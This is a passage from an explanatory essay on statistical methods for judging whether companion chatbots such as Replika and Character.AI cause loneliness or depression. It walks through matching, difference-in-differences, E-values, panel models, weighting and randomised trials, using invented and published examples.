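A method called difference-in-differences compares how users and non-users change over the same period, which can remove some unmeasured differences between the groups. Suppose that 4% of users' posts on a website sound lonely before they start using a chatbot and 6% do afterwards, while the figure for non-users rises from 3% to 4%. The users' figure rose by two percentage points and the non-users' by one, so the estimated effect is one percentage point. If users have always been a little gloomier than other people, that constant difference cancels out, but a difference that was already growing does not.

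### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues combined matching with difference-in-differences to analyze Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum, and collected everything these people posted on Reddit from a year before to a year after they first posted in any Replika forum.

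They compared these people with three groups: posters in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, posters in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals and had not posted about AI assistants. The last group had no natural starting date, so the researchers gave each person an artificial one.

Yuan and colleagues matched people on how often they posted, their 500 most common words, the emotional tone of their language and how often they already sounded lonely, depressed, anxious, stressed or suicidal. They dropped people without good matches, which left 1,984 Replika users. The results therefore provide little evidence about the Replika users who were least like everyone else on Reddit, and this group may well include some of the most isolated.

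Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23. That is just under the usual limit of 0.25, but it could still bias the results when the effects under study are small.

The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates for the main outcomes. The units appear to be percentage points of a person's posts. A positive number means the measured language increased among Replika users relative to the comparison group.

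| Language in posts | Against other chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

These results are more worrying than a single survey's because they account for how people wrote beforehand and show changes in the same direction relative to three different groups. However, the estimates from matching alone were less consistent. Compared with voice-assistant users, Replika users' anxious language fell by 20%, and their depressed language showed no significant difference. Two reasonable analyses of the same posts therefore gave different results for anxiety and depression, but consistent results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

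The apparent increase in loneliness among Replika users also comes mostly from declines in the comparison groups. On the measure that Yuan and colleagues report, lonely language barely changed among Replika users (+0.03), while it fell in all three comparison groups (by between 0.30 and 0.47). This difference is evidence of harm only if the Replika users would also have come to sound less lonely had they never tried Replika.

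#### Parallel trends

That "only if" is the central assumption of difference-in-differences, called parallel trends. It means that without the chatbot, users' outcomes would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. There are good reasons to doubt this, because people do not start using companion chatbots at random moments. Someone like Denise, who had recently moved to a new city, would probably have written lonelier posts that year even without a chatbot.

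Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, many of whom had started when they were lonely, working remotely or without other support. One had lost a partner and later modelled a chatbot on that person. If people on Reddit started in similar circumstances, their language would probably have diverged from other people's at about the time they began using Replika, even if Replika had no effect on them.

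The researchers checked the assumption by plotting the groups' language over the year before the starting date, and saw no systematic divergence. This is somewhat reassuring, but they had smoothed the lines, which could hide a sharp change in the last few weeks. Even perfectly parallel lines would only show that the groups had been changing together until the starting date, and couldn't reveal the effect of a later event such as a bereavement.

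The starting date is also uncertain, because it marks someone's first post in a Replika forum rather than their first conversation with Replika. If someone used Replika for six months before posting, those months fall in the "before" period, which could hide an effect that had already happened. And if people first visit the forum because something has gone wrong, the date may mark a crisis. For example, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, which Yuan and colleagues mention as a cause of widespread distress, could have brought people to the forum who had used Replika for years.

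#### What posts can measure

The researchers trained software to recognise lonely or depressed language from posts in forums devoted to those subjects, but someone who writes a lonely-sounding post may not be lonely. The software was right about 90% of the time in tests, which still means many false alarms when such language is rare. If 20 in every 1,000 posts are really lonely, and the software classifies 90% of both lonely and other posts correctly, it will flag 18 lonely posts and 98 others.

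Difference-in-differences cancels these errors if they stay constant, but joining a Replika forum changes what people write about. "My Replika kept me company when I had nobody" might count as lonely even if the writer is now happier. The researchers collected each person's entire Reddit history, which presumably includes the Replika forums, so such posts could appear only after the starting date. Similarly, a person who starts posting about Alexa adds posts about things like light switches, which dilute any lonely ones. These changes in topic may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, since lonely language also fell among people who never posted about AI.

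It is also unclear whether more distressed language is a bad sign. Replika users' posts contained more language associated with grief, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that chatbots may help people express and process difficult emotions. They treat more lonely or suicidal language, however, as a sign of risk. Both readings are plausible, but a person may write about loneliness because she can finally admit it, or about grief because she is getting worse. Posts can't show a diagnosis, and people who become too ill to post disappear from the data.

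Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that matching cannot rule out unmeasured causes such as life events, and they warn against applying their results to individuals. Their findings are a good reason to study companion chatbots further, especially their possible effects on suicidal thoughts, but they don't show that Replika made its users lonelier.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

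Critics can always object that some unmeasured difference explains a finding. It is more useful to ask how strong that difference would have to be. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit based on two numbers. Let *a* be how many times more common the hidden characteristic is among users than among non-users, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The largest ratio that it could produce with no help from the chatbot is

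B = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

B is smaller than both *a* and *b* when both exceed 1. A characteristic that is twice as common among users and triples the risk of depression could produce a ratio of at most 1.5. To fully explain a larger ratio, the characteristic would have to be more unevenly distributed, more harmful or both. The formula also applies when *a* and *b* describe several hidden characteristics together.

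VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this limit into a single number, the E-value. If *a* and *b* are equal, and B has to match the observed risk ratio RR, then solving the equation gives

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For the invented population, this is 2.35 + √(2.35 × 1.35), or about 4.1. A hidden characteristic that was 4.1 times as common among heavy users and multiplied the risk of depression by 4.1 could explain the whole finding. If one of these numbers were lower, the other would have to be higher.

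Loneliness is strong enough to explain the whole observed association. It is 4.6 times as common among heavy users (55.6% against 12.2%) and multiplies the risk of depression by six (30% against 5%). Putting these into the formula for B gives 2.86, which is more than the observed risk ratio of 2.35. If the survey had not measured loneliness, researchers could have reported an impressive-sounding E-value of 4.1 even though the chatbot had no effect.

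How reassuring an E-value is therefore depends on what else is known about the people involved. VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 7.2 for a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk. They worried that smoking might explain the difference, but it would have to be very strongly related to both feeding and death to do so. Loneliness is a more serious rival explanation in studies of companion chatbots, because these products are intended partly to relieve it.

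The student figures at the start of this section allow a rough check. If the comparison students can stand in for non-users, loneliness was 1.7 times as common among users (90% against 53%), so *a* is 1.7. Because B is always smaller than *a*, loneliness measured this way could not by itself produce a ratio of 2.35, however badly it affected people. This gives some support to the suspicion that chatbots do harm. But a yes-or-no measure that counts half of all students as lonely groups mild loneliness with severe loneliness, which may be much more concentrated among users. Earlier depression, poor sleep and social anxiety could also raise the ratio.

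To account for chance, VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With 1,000 people, the interval around 2.35 runs from about 1.6 to 3.4. The E-value for 1.6 is only 2.6, so a fairly ordinary hidden difference could make the data compatible with no effect.

Many surveys report odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference in risk when the outcome is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of the odds ratio before calculating the E-value if the outcome affects at least 15% of people, as loneliness usually does. An odds ratio of 4 then becomes a risk ratio of about 2, and the E-value is 3.4 instead of 7.5.

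### Adjusting away a real harm

Adjusting for every available variable can hide a real effect. Take the same 1,000 people and the same numbers, but suppose that nobody was lonely at the start and that the 180 heavy users were no different from anyone else. Over the year, heavy use made many of them lonely, and loneliness made some of them depressed. Here the chatbot caused about 20 of the 34 cases among heavy users. Yet if researchers compare lonely users with lonely non-users, they will again find 30% in both groups and conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

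Every number in the table is the same in both versions, but adjusting for loneliness was right only in the first, because there the loneliness came before the chatbot use rather than after it. A single survey doesn't record that order. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can help to establish it.

The Character.AI survey has this problem with friendships. When Zhang and colleagues included the size of people's close social networks in the model and left out intensity of use, the companionship coefficient shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the reduction friendships explain. Suppose they explain most of it. If people had few friends before they tried Character.AI, −0.22 is the fairer estimate, because −0.48 partly reflects their earlier isolation. If they lost friends because they spent their evenings on Character.AI,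 −0.22 leaves out some of the damage. Half of the participants had used the platform for over a year, which is long enough to lose touch with people.

### The people who quit

Studies that recruit current users also miss people who have stopped. Zhang and colleagues accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. The study therefore missed people who deleted the app after a miserable two weeks with one chatbot, as well as people who used it happily while they were lonely, then stopped after finding a partner. These omissions bias the results in opposite directions.

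Suppose that 100 lonely people start using a chatbot that has no effect on them. Within a year, 50 make friends, and 40 of those 50 stop using the chatbot because they no longer need it. Of the 50 who stay lonely, ten stop. A survey of current users will then find that 40 out of 50, or 80%, are lonely, even though only half of the original 100 still are. The chatbot looks harmful because most of the people who stopped being lonely also stopped using it.

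Now suppose that the chatbot harms 20 of 100 users, and 15 of them quit because of it, while ten of the other 80 also stop using it. Only five of the 75 who remain have been harmed, so the survey will find harm in about 7% of users when the true figure is 20%. The larger the share of harmed users who quit, the safer the product will look.

Quitting is common enough for this to matter. In the two-survey study of Character.AI users described earlier, about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots within roughly a year. Differences in who quits could also explain some of the patterns in the single survey. People who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely, which Zhang and colleagues see as consistent with a cycle in which use encourages more use. But the same pattern would appear if nobody's use increased and the least interested people quit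 first. The link between intense use and higher well-being could also arise because intense users who felt worse had already quit.

Researchers can avoid this error by recruiting people when they start using a chatbot and following all of them, including those who quit. People in such a study still choose whether to start, and only random assignment can remove the effect of that choice.

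## Which came first: reverse causation and feedback over months

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether someone became lonely before or after she began chatting for hours. If Denise had filled in a questionnaire every four months from January, the first would have recorded her loneliness when she was using the chatbot for only twenty minutes a day. Researchers could then compare her with people who were equally lonely in January. If they surveyed her only in December, they would have to rely on her memory of how she felt in January.

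The order of events can rule out some explanations. A depression that began in October can't have caused heavy chatbot use the previous March. But an earlier event doesn't necessarily cause a later one, because a third factor may cause both, one sooner than the other. Suppose moving to a new city makes people bored within a week and depressed within six months. Many would turn to a chatbot out of boredom long before they became depressed, so a panel study would find that chatbot use predicts depression even if the chatbot did no harm.

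### Predicting each from the other

Psychologists often analyse panel data with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both. If L is loneliness, U is chatbot use and t is the number of the survey, the model is

L(t) = a·L(t−1) + b·U(t−1) + error

U(t) = c·U(t−1) + d·L(t−1) + error.

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how much loneliness and use, respectively, persist from one survey to the next. A positive *b*, the first cross-lagged coefficient, means that among people who were equally lonely at the last survey, those who used the chatbot more then are lonelier now. A positive *d*, the second, means that among people who used it equally at the last survey, those who were lonelier then use it more now. Reverse causation alone should give a positive *d* and a *b* of zero, while feedback should make both positive.

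*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) used this model on 3,843 Chinese adolescents surveyed in spring and autumn 2022. Anxiety and depression in spring predicted dependence on AI in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict anxiety or depression in autumn, which looks like reverse causation. Using AI to escape from problems and for social contact both helped to account for the link, but using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. However, the study counted voice assistants and social robots as well as chatbots, and ChatGPT had barely appeared by the second survey, so the result may not apply to the AI companions people use now.

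### A person's usual level

The main criticism of the model, made in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (2015) by Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, is that it has no term for the lasting differences between people. It assumes, in the words of *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017), that there are "no trait-like individual differences that endure".

Suppose one man usually uses a chatbot for three hours a day and scores about 60 for loneliness, while another usually uses it for half an hour and scores about 40. Chatbot use has no effect on either man's loneliness. The first survey falls in a good week for the heavy user and a bad week for the light user, so both score 50. By the second survey, they are back to 60 and 40. Because they started with the same score and the heavy user ended up much lonelier, the difference appears as an effect of chatbot use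 in a cross-lagged model.

This error can be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. Suppose that 60% of the variation in both loneliness and use comes from lasting differences between people, that these lasting parts correlate at 0.5, and that the rest is random fluctuation. Even if neither variable affects the other, *b* and *d* will both be about 0.13 standard deviations.

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model addresses this by estimating each person's usual levels of loneliness and chatbot use, then applying the two equations only to departures from those levels. Researchers can then test whether a man who uses the chatbot more than usual is lonelier than usual at the next survey. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (2026) describes separating lasting differences between people from changes within a person as a key component of causal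 inference from panel data. The standard version of the model needs at least three surveys, because two are too few to distinguish a usual level from a passing fluctuation.

Huang and colleagues had only two. Lasting differences like those in the example would tend to create false links in both directions, so they could explain the link from poor mental health to later AI dependence. They are a less natural explanation for why no link was found from dependence to poor mental health.

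Methodologists still disagree about when to use which model. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) argues against the older model, and *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* is a reply to it. According to *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023), defenders of the older model point out that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, which the newer models set aside.

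That objection is important for slow harm. A woman who has talked to a chatbot every night for two years before the first survey may have become much lonelier because of it. Her usual levels of use and loneliness would then both be high. A model based only on departures from those levels would exclude the harm along with any differences that predate her chatbot use. Recruiting people before they start using chatbots would avoid this problem.

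Comparing people with themselves also doesn't remove the effect of circumstances that change during the study. When Denise's father fell ill in June, his illness alone may have made her lonelier than usual and led her to use the chatbot more.

### Four surveys over a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) may be the largest study of this question in chatbot research so far. It followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, including company and advice on life decisions, in the past four months. Between 26% and 30% had done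 so in each survey.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness both with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others and with a broader measure of social connection.

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse later? | Yes | No significant link |

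Both measures therefore support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only one supports the idea that chatbots then make them lonelier.

Dunn thinks this is because one measure changes more easily than the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says she would not expect chatbot use to reshape someone's whole self-image, and that its effect appears in feelings of isolation instead. This is plausible, because if chatbot use slowly weakens someone's social life, they could well feel isolated months before they stop thinking of themselves as a person with friends.

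But measurement error could produce the same pattern without any harm. A single question is usually a noisier measure than a broad questionnaire, and adjusting for a noisy measure of earlier loneliness removes only part of the false link between use and loneliness. Adjusting for the broader measure would remove more of it, which could explain why the link was not significant there. Still, a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, and a small effect on a stable characteristic would be hard to detect within a year.

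Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers commit to a prediction, a measure and a statistical model beforehand. In an exploratory analysis, they look for patterns that later studies can test, which gives them more chances to find a pattern by luck. Here the answer to the main question depends on which measure of loneliness is used. A follow-up study could commit to a measure in advance, preferably one with several questions about isolation instead of a single question.

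Something else in people's lives may instead have increased both their chatbot use and their isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link. Gradual changes such as drifting away from colleagues are harder to record as events.

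The gap between surveys matters too. If a bad week sent someone to a chatbot for comfort, and a week of chatting left her slightly more isolated, both changes would fall within the same four-month period, and the surveys could not show which came first. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) may be an example. Its six surveys of 753 Finnish adults showed that people were lonelier than usual when their internet use was more problematic than usual, but neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. Either the two affect each other quickly and the effects fade, or something else raises both at once.

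### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, which allows more time for a slow harm to build up. The first survey had 1,182 participants and the second had 439. They predicted well-being at the second survey from well-being at the first and chatbot use at both. They analyzed three measures of use separately: how intensely people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in them.

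None of the three at the first survey had a significant direct association with well-being a year later, with coefficients of only −0.03 or −0.04. But there was an indirect association through use at the second survey. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the first survey had use that was 0.42 standard deviations more intense at the second. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the second survey went with well-being 0.08 lower. Multiplying 0.42 by −0.08 gives an indirect association of about −0.03.

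The indirect association was −0.02 for confiding, and also for companionship when software identified it from people's own descriptions. When people instead chose their main purpose from a list, the association for companionship was −0.01 and not significant. These associations are small. Even a change of −0.03 would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

The second step in that multiplication is the weak one, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, which asked about daily time with chatbots over only the past week. A woman who had been miserable for a month before the second survey might well have chatted more that week. Her low mood would then have caused her use, but use would still have a negative coefficient in the model. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier wouldn't help, since her low mood began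 after that.

To test whether the timing of the measurement mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated use between the two surveys by taking weighted averages of each person's two measurements and adding random noise. The association with well-being was negative at every weighting, which they take as a sign that the finding is robust. But it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would expect this if unhappiness at the second survey was driving use at the time, although a chatbot that harms people quickly could produce the same pattern. Averages of two measurements also cannot show what people did in the months between.

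#### Did chatbots displace other people?

Zhang and colleagues also tested for social displacement. People who used chatbots more intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives another indirect association of about −0.02.

The study asked about in-person time only at the second survey, so it can't show that this time fell. A man who has always spent his evenings alone looks the same in these data as one who stopped seeing his friends after he found Character.AI. The data on in-person time, chatbot use and well-being all come from that one survey, and any of the three could have affected the others.

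Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person interaction mainly explains the link between chatbot use and low well-being, but their coefficients suggest a smaller role. For intensity of use, in-person time accounted for about −0.02 of the association. The remaining −0.06 was larger, though no longer statistically significant. Taken at face value, these coefficients imply that in-person time accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link.

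Even if the study had recorded a drop in face-to-face time, it would have needed a comparison with people who did not use chatbots, because face-to-face contact seems to have been declining for other reasons. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Valeria Pfeifer analyzed 22 studies in which people carried audio recorders. The number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, before today's chatbots existed. Some chatbot users would therefore probably have spent less time talking to people anyway.

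#### The 63% who did not come back

Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 743 did not answer the second. About 700 people had left Prolific, the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them, so the researchers could no longer contact them. This is more reassuring than if they had refused a second survey about chatbots, though people may leave Prolific because their lives have changed.

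People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense had 37% lower odds of answering the second survey, and those whose well-being was one standard deviation higher had 27% lower odds. If many of the people who dropped out were heavy users who stayed happy, their absence makes chatbots look more harmful than they are. Dropout may also account for part of the apparent fall in belonging between the surveys, because the first survey's averages include all 1,182 people and the second's include only the 439 who returned.

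Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to deal with this. They used each person's answers to the first survey, and the number of earlier tasks the person had completed successfully on Prolific, to estimate the probability that the person would return. They then calculated a term from that probability and added it to the models of well-being. Someone who returned despite a low predicted probability probably had unmeasured reasons for doing so, and the added term allows for the possibility that those reasons also relate to well-being.

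The number of earlier tasks is useful here because experienced survey-takers are more likely to return, and their experience presumably has little effect on their well-being. The correction depends on that being true and on assumptions about how the unmeasured reasons are distributed. In the models of well-being, the added term was close to zero and not significant, so there was no sign of the kind of bias this correction can detect. But if some people became too depressed to answer surveys, for reasons unrelated to anything in the first survey, no calculation on the remaining 439 can show what happened to them.

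### Loneliness as both result and cause

Suppose Denise's early chatbot use makes her lonelier by month 3, and this loneliness raises both her use for the rest of the year and her risk of depression. Her loneliness is then both an effect of early use and a confounder of the relationship between later use and depression. Evidence for Action (2021) describes the same structure in housing policy, where a family's income affects whether it receives a housing subsidy, and the subsidy affects its later income.

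An ordinary regression is therefore biased whether or not it adjusts for loneliness in month 3. UC Davis' *Treatment-Confounder Feedback*, course notes on Hernán and Robins's textbook, adds that adjusting doesn't even properly control for the confounding of later exposure.

An invented example with 400 people shows how large the errors can be. Half start as heavy users and half as light users, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Early heavy use makes people lonelier, so 60% of the early heavy users are lonely in month 3, compared with 20% of the early light users. In both groups, 75% of the lonely people and 25% of the rest use the chatbot heavily for the remainder of the year. By December, 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the rest are depressed, regardless of how much they used the chatbot after month 3.

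In this population, early heavy use raises the rate of depression from 16% to 28%, entirely by making people lonely, and later use has no effect. A researcher who doesn't know this might compare people who used the chatbot heavily all year with people who used it lightly all year.

- Without adjusting for loneliness, she finds depression in 34.5% of the first group and 12.3% of the second. The difference is 22 points, which is much too large, because lonely people were more likely to remain heavy users.
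- If she compares lonely people with lonely people and the rest with the rest, the difference is zero. She has removed the confounding, but also all of the harm that early use did through loneliness.

The correct answer is 12 points. She can get it by weighting people instead of adjusting for loneliness. Each person counts for

weight = P(use now | past use) / P(use now | past use, current state).

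Each person's weight is a ratio of two probabilities. The denominator is the probability that someone with her history and level of loneliness would use the chatbot as much as she does now. The numerator is the same probability without taking her loneliness into account. People therefore count for more when their use is less expected given their loneliness.

For the 200 early heavy users, 110 of whom remained heavy users, the calculation looks like this.

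| Month 3 | Later use | People | Depressed | Weight | People after weighting | Depressed after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Heavy | 90 | 36 | 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73 | 66 | 26.4 |
| Not lonely | Heavy | 20 | 2 | 0.55 / 0.25 = 2.2 | 44 | 4.4 |
| Lonely | Light | 30 | 12 | 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Not lonely | Light | 60 | 6 | 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 | 36 | 3.6 |

Before weighting, 82% of the later heavy users were lonely, compared with 33% of the later light users. After weighting, 60% of each group is lonely, so loneliness no longer confounds later use. The depression rate is 28% in both groups. For the 200 early light users, the same calculation gives a depression rate of 16% whatever their later use. The difference between heavy use all year and light use all year is therefore 12 points, which is the correct figure. It still includes the harm that early use did through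 loneliness, because the comparison was not restricted to equally lonely people.

The method, which statisticians call a marginal structural model, depends on several assumptions:

- The researchers have measured everything that affects both later use and depression, and have measured it each time it could change. If Denise's father's illness raises both and nobody asks about it, the weights won't remove its influence.
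- People in every state must have some chance of using the chatbot either heavily or lightly. If every lonely person became a heavy user, there would be no lonely light users to give extra weight to.
- The probabilities have to be right. In real studies a statistical model estimates them, and small errors matter when a probability is close to zero. If only 2% of the lonely early heavy users became light users, each of them would have a weight of about 16, and a few unusual people could decide the result.

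Weighting also can't make up for a poor measure of loneliness, or for surveys too far apart to catch the changes that drive use.

Researchers have already used such models to study loneliness, though not in connection with chatbots. VanderWeele, Hawkley and colleagues (2011), in *A Marginal Structural Model Analysis for Loneliness*, applied them to loneliness and depressive symptoms. VanderWeele, Hawkley and Cacioppo (2012), in *On the Reciprocal Association Between Loneliness and Subjective Well-being*, used yearly data on older adults near Chicago to estimate effects in both directions. Their results suggest that if someone intervened on loneliness both one and two years before well-being was measured, only the more recent intervention would affect it. A similar analysis for chatbots could estimate whether last year's heavy use still does harm after someone has cut back. A panel with repeated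 measures of use and loneliness, like the one Folk and Dunn followed, would suit this analysis.

### Heavy use as a first symptom

Marcus, another invented example, has bipolar disorder but doesn't know it. The illness causes episodes of mania, periods of unusually high energy, racing thoughts and little need for sleep. In the first week of May he starts sleeping three hours a night. He has a lot to say and nobody else is awake at four in the morning, so his chatbot use rises from twenty minutes a day to six hours. On 20 May his family takes him to hospital, where a psychiatrist diagnoses mania.

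A man's chat log might show two weeks of very heavy use before he was diagnosed with mania, even though the mania began before the heavy use. Early-symptom bias means treating use prompted by the early symptoms of an illness as the cause of that illness. Epidemiologists know the problem from studies of medicines. People take painkillers for the first pains of an undiagnosed disease, and the painkillers then seem to cause it. A panel study can have the same bias if it dates an illness from its diagnosis, even if it records use and diagnosis in the right order.

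The chatbot could still have harmed Marcus. Losing sleep can make mania worse, so if the conversations kept him awake when he might otherwise have gone to bed, they may have turned a mild episode into a severe one. That feedback would make the chatbot partly responsible for the episode's severity, though not for its onset. When psychosis follows weeks of intense chatting, there is the same question of whether the chatbot started the episode or made it worse.

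A common way to reduce the bias is to ignore use in a fixed period before the diagnosis, called a lag. With a lag of two months, a study would count Marcus's use only up to 20 March, when he was still a light user, and his case would no longer count as evidence against the chatbot. The best lag depends on how long the illness usually develops before it is diagnosed. Researchers seldom know this exactly, but they can try several lags and see how the result changes. If heavy use six months before diagnosis still predicts mania, early symptoms probably don't explain the link, though lasting differences between users and non-users could.

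If the association disappears after a lag of a few weeks, which excludes chatbot use just before diagnosis, either early symptoms or a chatbot that causes harm within days may have produced it, because the lag removes both effects. Lags work even less well for illnesses that develop slowly. If Denise's depression began in March and her doctor diagnosed it in December, a two-month lag would still count seven months of use that the depression may have caused. A ten-month lag would exclude those months, but it would also exclude nearly all her chatbot use.

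In such cases, a more accurate date for the start of the illness is more useful than a longer lag. Marcus's sister may remember when he stopped sleeping, and his phone or watch may have recorded it. If the sleepless nights came first, his heavy use probably began as a symptom. If he had already been chatting for hours every evening for a month while sleeping normally, early mania would be a much weaker explanation for the heavy use.

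## What randomised trials have found and whom they leave out

Randomised trials avoid the difficulties with timing because chance decides who uses a chatbot. Someone like Marcus, whose mania is just beginning, would be as likely to land in the comparison group as in the chatbot group. This makes trials the best evidence on how chatbots affect the people who take part.

But random assignment only makes the groups alike at the start, and people may then ignore instructions or drop out. If the most miserable chatbot users stop answering questionnaires, those who remain will seem happier than the whole group would have. Participants also know whether they are talking to a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial often can't tell the drug from a placebo. Someone who has read that chatbots cause loneliness may therefore notice her own loneliness more. Random assignment also doesn't affect who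 volunteers for the trial.

### The amount of use in the ChatGPT trial

Random assignment also guards against pre-existing differences only in the comparisons it covers, and a trial can report others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week ChatGPT trial that assigned 981 people to nine conditions, combining three modes of conversation (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Neither mode nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised. People who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so that comparison was not randomised.

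The finding about heavier use is observational, although it comes from a randomised trial. Participants were randomly assigned how to talk to the chatbot and what to talk about, but they chose how long to talk. Suppose one woman chats for five minutes a day, and another in the same condition chats for an hour because she can't sleep. If the second woman is lonelier after four weeks, the cause could be the chatbot, the insomnia or whatever is keeping her awake. The finding therefore deserves about as much weight as the same finding from a four-week panel study.

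Researchers can sometimes use random assignment to study something they did not assign. For example, people randomly assigned a voice chatbot might talk for longer than people assigned a text chatbot. Researchers could use that difference to estimate how the amount of use affects loneliness, but only if voice had no other influence on loneliness, and a warm voice could well soothe or unsettle people in itself. Randomising the amount directly, for instance by giving people different daily limits, would be better.

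The trial found no effect of mode or topic. This is an experimental result, but a narrow one, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

### Warm chatbots and emotional conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also compared versions of one chatbot, but controlled its behaviour more tightly. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made it seek a relationship with the user by joking, professing feelings, claiming to have had experiences and expressing interest in getting closer. They added or subtracted this pattern at strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking setting in the trial). At 0, the model was unchanged.

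This method has an advantage over instructing a chatbot to be friendly or formal, because a user's requests can override those instructions. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different style, chatbots that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered versions changed by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, selected to resemble the population in age, sex and race. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomised how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed their emotional and personal lives or British policy. About 90% of participants completed the month, and the researchers found no difference in drop-out between the groups.

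Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). For emotional health, the estimated difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This is more informative than a null result from a small trial because the interval is compatible with only a very small average effect over a month, at least in people like these participants.

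The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed policy. That gap would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The interval, from 0.01 to 0.11, only just excludes zero.

The clearest effects were on attachment:

- People with relationship-seeking chatbots were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale.
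- They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. Emotional conversation raised this inclination by 7.5 points.
- Yet the chatbots' charm wore off. Participants found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

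The paper calls these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but it's debatable whether the pattern is a harm. The pattern comes from ratings of sadness and liking, and relationship-seeking chatbots did not measurably worsen participants' average health. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only an increase, which makes a significant result easier to obtain. Still, the first month of a slow harm might look roughly like this, with people wanting a habit more and enjoying it less. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, but not of what that attachment leads to.

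#### The comparison between two studies

Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 other people had only one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. This group approximates one that didn't use a chatbot. Compared with it, people who had discussed policy for a month scored 0.09 standard deviations better on emotional health, while people who had discussed emotional matters scored about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who have emotional conversations may be missing a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

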